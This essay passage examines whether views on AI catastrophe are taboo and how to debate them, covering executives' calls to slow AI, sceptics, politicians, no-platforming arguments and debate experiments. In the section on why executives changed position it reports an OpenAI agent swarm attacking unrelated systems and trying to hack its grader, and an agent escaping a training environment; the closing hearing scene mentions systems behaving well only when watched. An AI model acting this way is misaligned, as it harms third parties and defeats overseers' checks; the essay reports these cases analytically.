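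People were still more cautious about making stronger proposals that autumn. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at a conference in Berkeley in October suggested limiting how intelligent AI systems may become. He couldn't name them because the sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule covered everything said in the sessions, so the speakers' anonymity doesn't show that they were afraid to state this view publicly. Altman and Brockman published a similar idea eight weeks later.

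OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would check whether companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

### Why the executives changed their position

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that progress has become drastically faster since about the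 summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

This fits the timing, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic gives it some independent support. It is also convenient for Amodei, since it means he was right both to oppose a pause in 2023 and to want a slower pace now. The people who asked for the pause had an answer to his question. They wanted AI companies and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which wouldn't have required smarter models.

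His second reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a swarm like this could take over the internet. In September, an OpenAI agent also escaped from a training environment. Constantin reports that the company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

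Incidents like these help explain why the calls became more urgent in the autumn. They explain the July statement less well, because it doesn't mention any incident and its signatories based their request on the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research.

The campaigners' contribution is hard to measure. People in Grace's circle have credited her essay with making the goal of slowing AI much more common. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. In Kuran's model, too, early speakers embolden later ones. But Amodei still thinks the campaigners of 2023 were wrong, so they don't seem to have persuaded him at the time. They may have kept people discussing the idea until he had his own reasons to want it.

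The remaining explanation is money. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks that Amodei means what he says but isn't worried enough to delay the sale, and that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Scientific American reported that other sceptics had already taken the company's warnings about self-improving AI as "business strategy", and quoted one computer scientist who complained of a "hype train".

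The leading company does gain if a slowdown keeps companies in their current order. That doesn't explain why OpenAI, which Karpf says was losing to Anthropic, also wants limits. A cynic could reply that OpenAI wants to hold back the leader. But if wanting a slowdown is selfish for both the leader and a company behind it, the self-interest theory fits too many outcomes to be of much use. It also doesn't easily explain why staff at several rival companies signed the same statement, although many of them own shares.

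Faster progress therefore seems to best explain why the executives spoke in 2026, and the incidents added urgency. Commercial interest probably had more influence on what they asked for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and asks for laws on testing and outside evaluators, two areas where Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps. Karpf has good reason to be suspicious of that. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days before the first essay. At least one employee, then, thought the company wasn't doing enough.

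All of this can be explained without a taboo among the executives. They argued openly against a pause in 2023, and many people argued with them. Grace's puzzle is about a different group, the people who already expected a catastrophe in 2022. Faster AI progress in 2026 can't explain why they were so reluctant four years earlier. Their reluctance probably came from a mixture of tactics, pessimism about coordination and loyalty to friends.

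### Doubt among people who work on AI risk

Sceptics say they too have been shut out. The economist Robin Hanson argued at length with Yudkowsky about runaway AI in 2008, when few other people were interested. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) says he used to be part of the conversation as a relative sceptic, but that it has since grown much larger and "it seems years since others in this convo engaged me on it".

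People could have ignored Hanson for many reasons. By 2022 most people in the field had joined long after that debate, and those who had been there longer may have felt they had already answered him. Hanson had also said fairly little on the subject. When his essay appeared, readers posted it twice on a forum for people who worry about AI. One dismissed it as trash, while another tried to work out exactly where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. In 2024 Liron Shapira, who later hosted the debate between Ball and Tegmark, debated Hanson at length in public. Hanson's complaint may have been accurate when he made it, but the others had not excluded him permanently.

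In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio describes attending conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) without believing that it is on the way. He compares this to sitting through a service in someone else's church. He finds the people there friendly and well-meaning, but he has noticed that when people raise doubts in policy discussions, they apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't. He thinks this ritual earns them credibility with the group.

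That observation is useful because people don't usually apologise for a view unless they expect someone to mind it. But the penalty Salvaggio describes is mild. Anyone who demands that the group admit how implausible such AI is may hear that this is unhelpful, or that they are bringing politics into a technical discussion. He also says that people can disbelieve in such AI without others thinking them unserious.

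He also suggests an ordinary reason, which is that people who want to influence legislators get very little time with them and don't want to spend it arguing about basic assumptions. Some of his listeners may also have thought he was wrong. Three months after an AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, he wrote that apparent improvements in AI are often design tricks that make users trust it more. An expert could reject that claim on the evidence without wanting to silence him.

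Swoboda and colleagues looked for published scepticism about extinction from AI. They say that critics get plenty of coverage in newspapers and opinion pieces, but that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical position rigorously. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so at least one of them can't be accused of exaggerating how neglected his own side is.

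Their claim is an impression, since they didn't count papers or ask journals which ones they had rejected. They cite a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who had also published a sceptical paper, "Against the singularity hypothesis", in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Sceptical papers could be scarce even without bias, because a philosopher who thinks the danger is imaginary would usually rather write about something else, while one who thinks it could end the world may devote a career to it. A charge of bias would need the same two-sided comparison as the planner's complaint about her journal.

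The same process affects hiring. Organisations that exist to prevent an AI catastrophe mostly attract and employ people who believe one is possible. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk, even if none of them is afraid to speak. LeCun and Trump show that doubt is not taboo outside that group.

### What politicians say in private

MIRI's Nate Soares reported in mid-2025 that some elected officials agreed with him in private but wouldn't say so in public. He describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with worries "much bigger than that", including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

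The guests at that table were the ones who held back. They seem to have assumed a politician would think them mad, much as the men in Riyadh misjudged one another. Soares also says that members of Congress privately praised his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, but that none would endorse it publicly.

Soares openly acknowledges that his evidence is selective. He can't share all the details of these dinners. Most of the elected officials he and Yudkowsky approached about the book declined to comment, and he doesn't know what they think. Those who meet him are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Politicians are also practised at being agreeable, and Soares reports their private praise "for whatever that's worth". His best figures come from national security professionals. He recalls approaching about seven, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified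 statement and one had no time. That response is impressive, but the sample is tiny and he chose it himself.

Soares doesn't report that any politician suffered for speaking. Even a worried politician has good reasons to keep quiet about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A senator who endorses it appears to endorse its forecast and its call for a worldwide ban, and may accept neither. Some people told Soares that officials were probably just saying what they thought their supporters wanted to hear. If officials say one thing to him and another to voters, we can't tell from his report which they believe.

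Some politicians were already discussing the subject openly. Soares mentions that Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, though Cruz's tone was rather dismissive. When asked whether the government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vice-President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked at a congressional hearing whether a country might lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to deal with.

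In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to government tests, including for loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders warned publicly that superintelligent AI might escape human control. By December, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI, whose statement refers to the risk of extinction. ControlAI publishes the names of only those who sign, not those who refuse, so the total doesn't show what Parliament as a whole thinks.

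These statements show that legislators could voice the fear and keep their seats, but not whether Soares was right about the particular people he met. Checking that would require knowing what those politicians said in private before they spoke in public, and he isn't free to name them.

### "AI safety" in official names

In 2025 several people noticed that governments had stopped using the phrase "AI safety", and they were largely right. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. The same month, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

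In March, *Wired* reported a more direct instruction. The American institute had sent its outside partners a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. Instead, the institute asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A scientist who depended on the institute's goodwill could easily infer that work on the dropped topics was unwelcome.

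Governments continued to support AI safety research after moving away from the term. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The British institute also supports the International AI Safety Report, which kept "safety" in its title for the 2026 edition.

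By the autumn of 2026 the White House was promoting its own phrase, "super intelligence". Newton writes that Trump was insisting that everyone use it, days after the heads of AI companies had signed a "morally binding" accord with him. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to Amodei's own proposal for outside evaluators, according to Amodei. An official could therefore discuss the control of advanced AI in words the president liked.

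All this shows that governments changed their labels and, to some extent, their priorities. It is weak evidence that "AI safety" became taboo, because an agency may rename itself to please a new minister even if no one is afraid to use the old name. A stronger sign would be an official who lost a post or a grant for using the term, but the reports of the renaming didn't mention one.

### Written restraints

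A contract or a law can also keep people quiet, and it is much easier to check than a taboo. In May 2024 the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

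Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and wouldn't. It released most former employees from the agreement. The next month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

The OpenAI agreement is by far the clearest of these cases, because the group, the rule, the penalty and the date the rule ended can all be identified. But it covered only criticism of OpenAI, so an employee who had signed it could still say that AI might kill everyone. Outsiders could not tell from his silence about the company what he thought of it.

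Competition law may stop rival companies from making agreements that would help them slow down together, but their executives can still argue for such agreements in public, as Amodei has done. He says some of these agreements are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

| What was said to be off-limits | Group | Documented penalty | Evidence of a taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of extinction | AI researchers before 2023 | Ridicule | Moderate for junior researchers, weak for famous ones |
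| Slowing AI | People who feared catastrophe, around 2022 | None, though some expected to lose the goodwill of AI researchers | Weak to moderate |
| Slowing AI | Staff of leading AI companies, 2026 | None, and two companies endorsed the July letter | Very weak |
| Doubt about AI risk | People who work on it | Being ignored or called unhelpful | Weak to moderate |
| Fear of superintelligence | American politicians, 2025 | None | Weak |
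| The phrase "AI safety" | American and British agencies, 2025 | None for individuals | Weak, though the change of wording is well documented |
| Criticism of OpenAI | Its former employees, until 2024 | Threatened loss of earned shares | Strong evidence of a restraint, but by contract |

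## Deciding whether to debate, and how

People can discuss most AI positions that others have called off-limits, but nobody has to accept every invitation to do so. Someone who thinks a question is settled can argue it again, point to an existing argument, or decline to debate it.

Suppose a local radio station asks a doctor to debate whether the measles vaccine is safe. She can go on air and make the case again, decline but send the producer a clear summary of the evidence, or simply decline. Much depends on whether the station would drop the item if she declines or give her opponent the whole half-hour.

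Pointing to an existing argument saves time and still gives the questioner something to examine. Pinker did this when he turned down a staged debate with Alexander and answered him in print. But the argument has to address the questioner's objection, and new evidence can make it outdated, just as new evidence means a speaker who has already defended a claim has to defend it again. For example, a 2022 essay on why AI is harmless probably won't mention agents that hack other companies.

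### The case for refusing

Nobody has time to answer every claim. Under an essay that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, posted on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted Jeremy Gillen's remark that people constantly meet wild claims, from conspiracy theories to get-rich-quick schemes, and often lack the time or expertise to evaluate them. Lacking time or expertise is a good reason to leave a claim alone, but it doesn't justify telling other people that the claim is false.

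In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues that an invitation to speak is itself evidence for the speaker's view. He calls this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how people formed their beliefs. For example, a man may find the case for flying to Las Vegas tonight compelling until he remembers that he is drunk. That gives him a reason to distrust his judgement, even though it isn't evidence about Las Vegas itself. A university's invitation gives people a reason to trust the speaker's judgement, because it suggests that she is competent and sincere. Anybody can stand on a soapbox in Hyde Park, but the university has chosen her from many possible speakers.

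A good reply doesn't cancel the evidence that an invitation provides. If a university invites someone who denies climate change, a scientist can refute what she says about the climate, but the audience still knows that the university thought her worth hearing. They would trust the invitation less if they learned that she was a major donor or the dean's cousin. Levy concludes that when we know a view is false, we have a reason not to give its supporters a platform, though other reasons may outweigh it.

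The argument that inviting someone to debate lends credibility to a mistaken view is weak when applied to the leading figures on either side of the AI debate. Bengio and LeCun have both won the Turing Award, so a university invitation adds little to their standing. The argument also depends on knowing that the speaker is wrong, and nobody can claim to know that about either man's view of AI catastrophe while experts disagree so widely.

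Jeremy Fantl, another philosopher, defends ignoring some arguments that we can't answer. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), he starts from the claim that you can know something is true even if you can't find the flaw in an argument against it. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who can't say where he went wrong still know things move. Fantl adds that you should act on what you know. If you know a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it, and if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't let it lower your confidence. He applies this to disputed matters too, such as whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy.

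Fantl's reasoning applies only to people who actually know, and he admits that his book offers little advice on how to tell. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both use it to ignore each other, and at least one of them would be making a mistake. Fantl accepts that we might still discuss such arguments to convince an audience or to understand a friend. But he finds it hard to argue with someone after privately deciding that nothing they say will move him, because he risks deceiving or patronising them.

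### The case for answering

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it and hold it as a "dead dogma". They also lose the chance to discover that it is wrong. For example, an AI researcher who has dismissed fears of extinction since 2015 may realize, when a student asks him why, that he did so mainly because machines couldn't write a decent essay, which they now can.

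Refusing to debate is also unfair to people who have never heard the arguments. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated runaway AI in 2008, but someone who was in primary school then was too young to follow it. If everyone who knows the arguments considers the question settled, newcomers will have to learn them second-hand.

Xin (2026) points out in *Not up for debate?* that evidence can settle a question while the public is still arguing about it, as it has with climate change. If a university refuses to hear a popular climate sceptic, his supporters may distrust the university instead of him. Xin acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on the effects of such refusals. She also warns that people tend to distort views they oppose when presenting them, so an organiser who wants a fair account of a view should usually ask someone who holds it.

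Levy agreed with a reader who objected that refusing to debate carries a real risk, because excluded speakers present themselves as brave truth-tellers. But he noted that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just to say they had taken part. He thinks the greater danger may differ from issue to issue, and that finding out which it is will partly require experiments.

### What happens when nobody replies

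In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments on whether it helps to answer someone who denies well-established science. They analysed responses from 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five experiments were about vaccination against an invented disease, and one about action on climate change.

For instance, participants first said what they thought of the vaccine and whether they would have it. Then they heard or read an interview with a denier. In one version, he said that nobody should expect people to have the vaccine until it was 100% safe. Some participants got only the interview, while others also got a reply from an advocate for science, who gave facts about the vaccine's safety, exposed the denier's technique, or did both. To expose the technique, the advocate explained that 100% safety is an "impossible expectation", because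 no medical product can guarantee it. Participants then answered the same questions again.

| Comparison | Benefit for attitudes | Benefit for intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, compared with none | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Giving facts, compared with not giving them | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exposing the technique, compared with not exposing it | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. A benefit of 0.49 means the average person who got a reply came out better than about 69% of those who got none. Doing both was not reliably better than doing one, so an advocate can choose whichever suits her. Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replies backfired, even among people who distrusted vaccines. Compared with silence, a reply helped those people by roughly 12 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and helped people who trusted vaccines by 5 to 7. Schmid and Betsch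 treat that difference as only suggestive because they hadn't designed the experiments to measure it.

An advocate's reply reduced the damage, but in most of the experiments people still ended up less favourable to the scientific position than they had been at the start. Schmid and Betsch therefore recommend taking part unless refusing would cancel the event, in which case the advocate should refuse. So the doctor should ask the radio station whether the programme will go ahead without her.

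These results concern what people said immediately afterwards. Nobody checked whether the effects lasted, and because the disease was invented, nobody could check who got vaccinated.

### When two speakers make experts look evenly split

A debate can mislead its audience even if both speakers are honest, because giving each side one speaker may suggest that experts are evenly divided. Journalists call this false balance. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether it happens even when people know exactly how many experts are on each side.

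He showed 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
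| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% |

On the first two statements, people who had read the comments saw much less agreement among the economists than the other participants did. They were also less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the last two statements, where the economists really were divided, the comments made little difference.

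Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each of ten films, and some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics had mostly praised and films that had divided them. The effect was fairly small in the first two studies but larger in a third, where people had to rate each excerpt and so pay attention to it. Koehler suspects that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than two written sentences, but didn't test this.

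Organisers can reduce the problem by warning the audience about it. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes experiments with mock television discussions about vaccination. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand reduced the damage, at least among university students, but putting more advocates than deniers on the panel didn't. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* reports that people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement stressing how widely experts agree.

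### Why AI risk is a harder case

Schmid and Betsch knew what the scientific view was, so they could measure success by how far listeners moved towards it. Nobody can score a debate on AI catastrophe this way, because we can't tell whether a skilful reply moves the audience towards the truth or away from it.

It is also harder to say what counts as a debating trick. A denier who wants a vaccine to be 100% safe is asking for something no medicine can offer. Tegmark's demand that companies make a strong case for safety may also be impossible to meet for a superintelligence, but calling it an impossible expectation wouldn't answer him, because he would say that this is a reason not to build one.

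Koehler's economics results suggest that balance does the most damage where experts largely agree, so organisers need to consider which claim about AI is being debated. Most experts in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A programme that gives equal time to someone who disagrees could hide that agreement. Experts were far more divided over when anyone should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, so having two opposing guests debate that question would probably do little harm.

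When the debate is about whether AI will cause extinction, the bigger problem is the choice of guests. A producer who wants a lively half-hour may book one person who thinks extinction is nearly certain and another who thinks the idea is nonsense. Neither represents typical experts, who put the chance at a few per cent. A guest who said "perhaps 5%, and I'd like better safety tests" would be closer to their view, but less lively.

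### The Munk Debate

The best-known public debate about AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, in front of a sold-out hall. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
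| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates declared the sceptics the winners of its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) because the vote had moved three points their way. But von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers had to collect the second vote by email. An early report put support for the motion at 61%, and von Wendt says nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied.

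A low response rate could have produced the whole shift. Suppose 1,000 people were in the hall, 670 of them supported the motion, and nobody changed their mind. If half of the supporters and 57% of the opponents answered the email, the second vote would be 64% to 36%.

The shift also doesn't measure how many people the speakers persuaded. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds. Munk Debates announced afterwards that only 3% had, but three points is the *net* change. If 15% had moved towards the sceptics and 12% the other way, the result would have been the same, even though more than a quarter of the audience would have changed their minds.

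The motion was ambiguous about whether a danger counts as a threat if people are expected to control it. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but expected people to keep it under control, whereas Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the danger so that they would prevent it. A voter who agreed with both LeCun and Bengio about the need for control could have voted either way.

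Audience votes can show whether a debate changed opinion in the room, if organisers record each person's answer before and after. They would be more informative if each person gave a probability and a reason, and did so again a month later. Even then, the votes would measure persuasion, and the more persuasive side may be wrong.

### Should a speaker treat the danger as obvious?

In a mid-2025 LessWrong post advising people to speak of AI danger without shame, Soares originally told them to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible".

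Soares thinks many people who fear superintelligence talk instead about something more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon, and that listeners can sense this. His example is SB 1047, the California bill that Ball opposed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they produced a bill that, in his words, "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". He thinks some politicians therefore took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry for the benefit of established companies. A friend of his who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares admits that he and his friend each found a way to read the events as support for what they already believed.

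Buck Shlegeris replied that it is good not to seem ashamed, because a speaker who is relaxed about disagreement makes it easier for others to state their real objections. But he thought it was generally a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't think it is. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, is an ideologue, or has no idea how many people disagree with him. It also makes it harder for them to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?"

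Shlegeris prefers to tell people which of his claims he expects them to find easy to accept and which he expects them to find hard. For example, he tries to make clear that "AI is a huge deal" is easier than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He said someone once criticised him for making strange beliefs sound obvious in a talk. He had hoped the audience would push back, but hadn't made that clear enough.

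Soares agreed that it is usually helpful and kind to consider what the other person already believes. He also wrote, "I am not advocating that anyone pretend they think something is obvious" when they don't, and he later reworded the essay. He said that people who spend their time arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% can sound hesitant when a politician asks how bad things are. Yet many of them are quite sure that companies are being reckless by trying to build superintelligence with so little understanding of it, and he wants them to say that first. Shlegeris doubted that this problem was common, and said he knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason.

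Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that agreeing the situation is reckless doesn't settle how to stop it. The objector argued that people who put the risk at about 25% can imagine many ways for a campaign to stop AI to make things much worse, and drew a comparison with leftists in Iran who said that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. The leftists had a point, but so much depended on *how* the regime ended that the slogan was a poor guide. Someone replied that people with such doubts often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would love everyone to stop if it could be done well. The objector conceded this and promised to say that part more often.

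Soares and Shlegeris disagree less than their opening statements suggest. Both want speakers to say what they believe without feigning certainty. Shlegeris's advice is safer for a mixed audience, because listeners who already agree lose nothing when a speaker invites questions. The Dutch experiments described earlier give him only limited support, since they tested speakers who answered "that speaks for itself" when asked for a reason. Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment on AI warnings.

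One commenter noticed a difference in wording that helps reconcile the two men's advice. Soares's examples of good, plain speech mostly stated the speaker's own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it". His bad examples included "we can all agree", which presses the listener to go along. A speaker can be blunt about what she thinks and still leave others free to disagree.

### Questions to ask

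If someone tells you that a matter is obvious, you can ask:

1. Which claim do you mean: that it could happen, that the risk is serious, that it probably will happen, or that we should adopt your policy?
2. What is your main reason, or where can I read it?
3. Which well-informed people disagree, and why?
4. What would change your mind?
5. If I accept the danger, why is your proposal better than a milder one?

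If you are tempted to call something obvious, you can ask yourself:

1. Is it obvious to these listeners, or only to me?
2. Could I give the main reason in two sentences?
3. Do I sound more certain than I am?
4. If I refuse to discuss it, will the discussion go ahead without me?

Imagine a state senate committee is hearing evidence on a proposed three-year halt to large AI training runs. Ruth Hale, a campaigner, begins, "It's obvious that this technology is going to kill us." Senator Ortiz asks whether she means that it could or that it will. "That it probably will, if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods," says Hale. Ortiz asks why. Hale, who has now thought about her listeners, says, "Nobody knows how to give these systems goals that are safe for us, and one that was smarter than us could stop us from correcting it. That's obvious to me after ten years, but I realise it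 may not be to you."

Ortiz asks who disagrees. Hale says most researchers put the risk well below half, because they expect someone to find a solution in time. She would change her mind if a very capable system kept accepting correction in tests where it had a real chance to resist. "Then why not make the companies run those tests," says Ortiz, "instead of halting everything?" Hale answers that nobody can use today's tests to tell a safe system from one that behaves well because people are watching. Ortiz points out that the companies could move their training to the next state. "Yes," says Hale. "I don't have a good answer. It would have to be a federal law."

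The next witness, Tom Brandt, represents the companies. "This is science fiction," he says, "and I won't dignify it with a reply." Ortiz tells him the committee will vote on Thursday whether he replies or not, and asks if he means a catastrophe is impossible or only unlikely. "Unlikely," says Brandt, "under one in a hundred." Ortiz asks what he bases that on, and he says engineers can always switch a system off. "Have you tested that on your newest model?" Brandt says they have. "Then send us the results, including the times it didn't work, before Thursday," says Ortiz.
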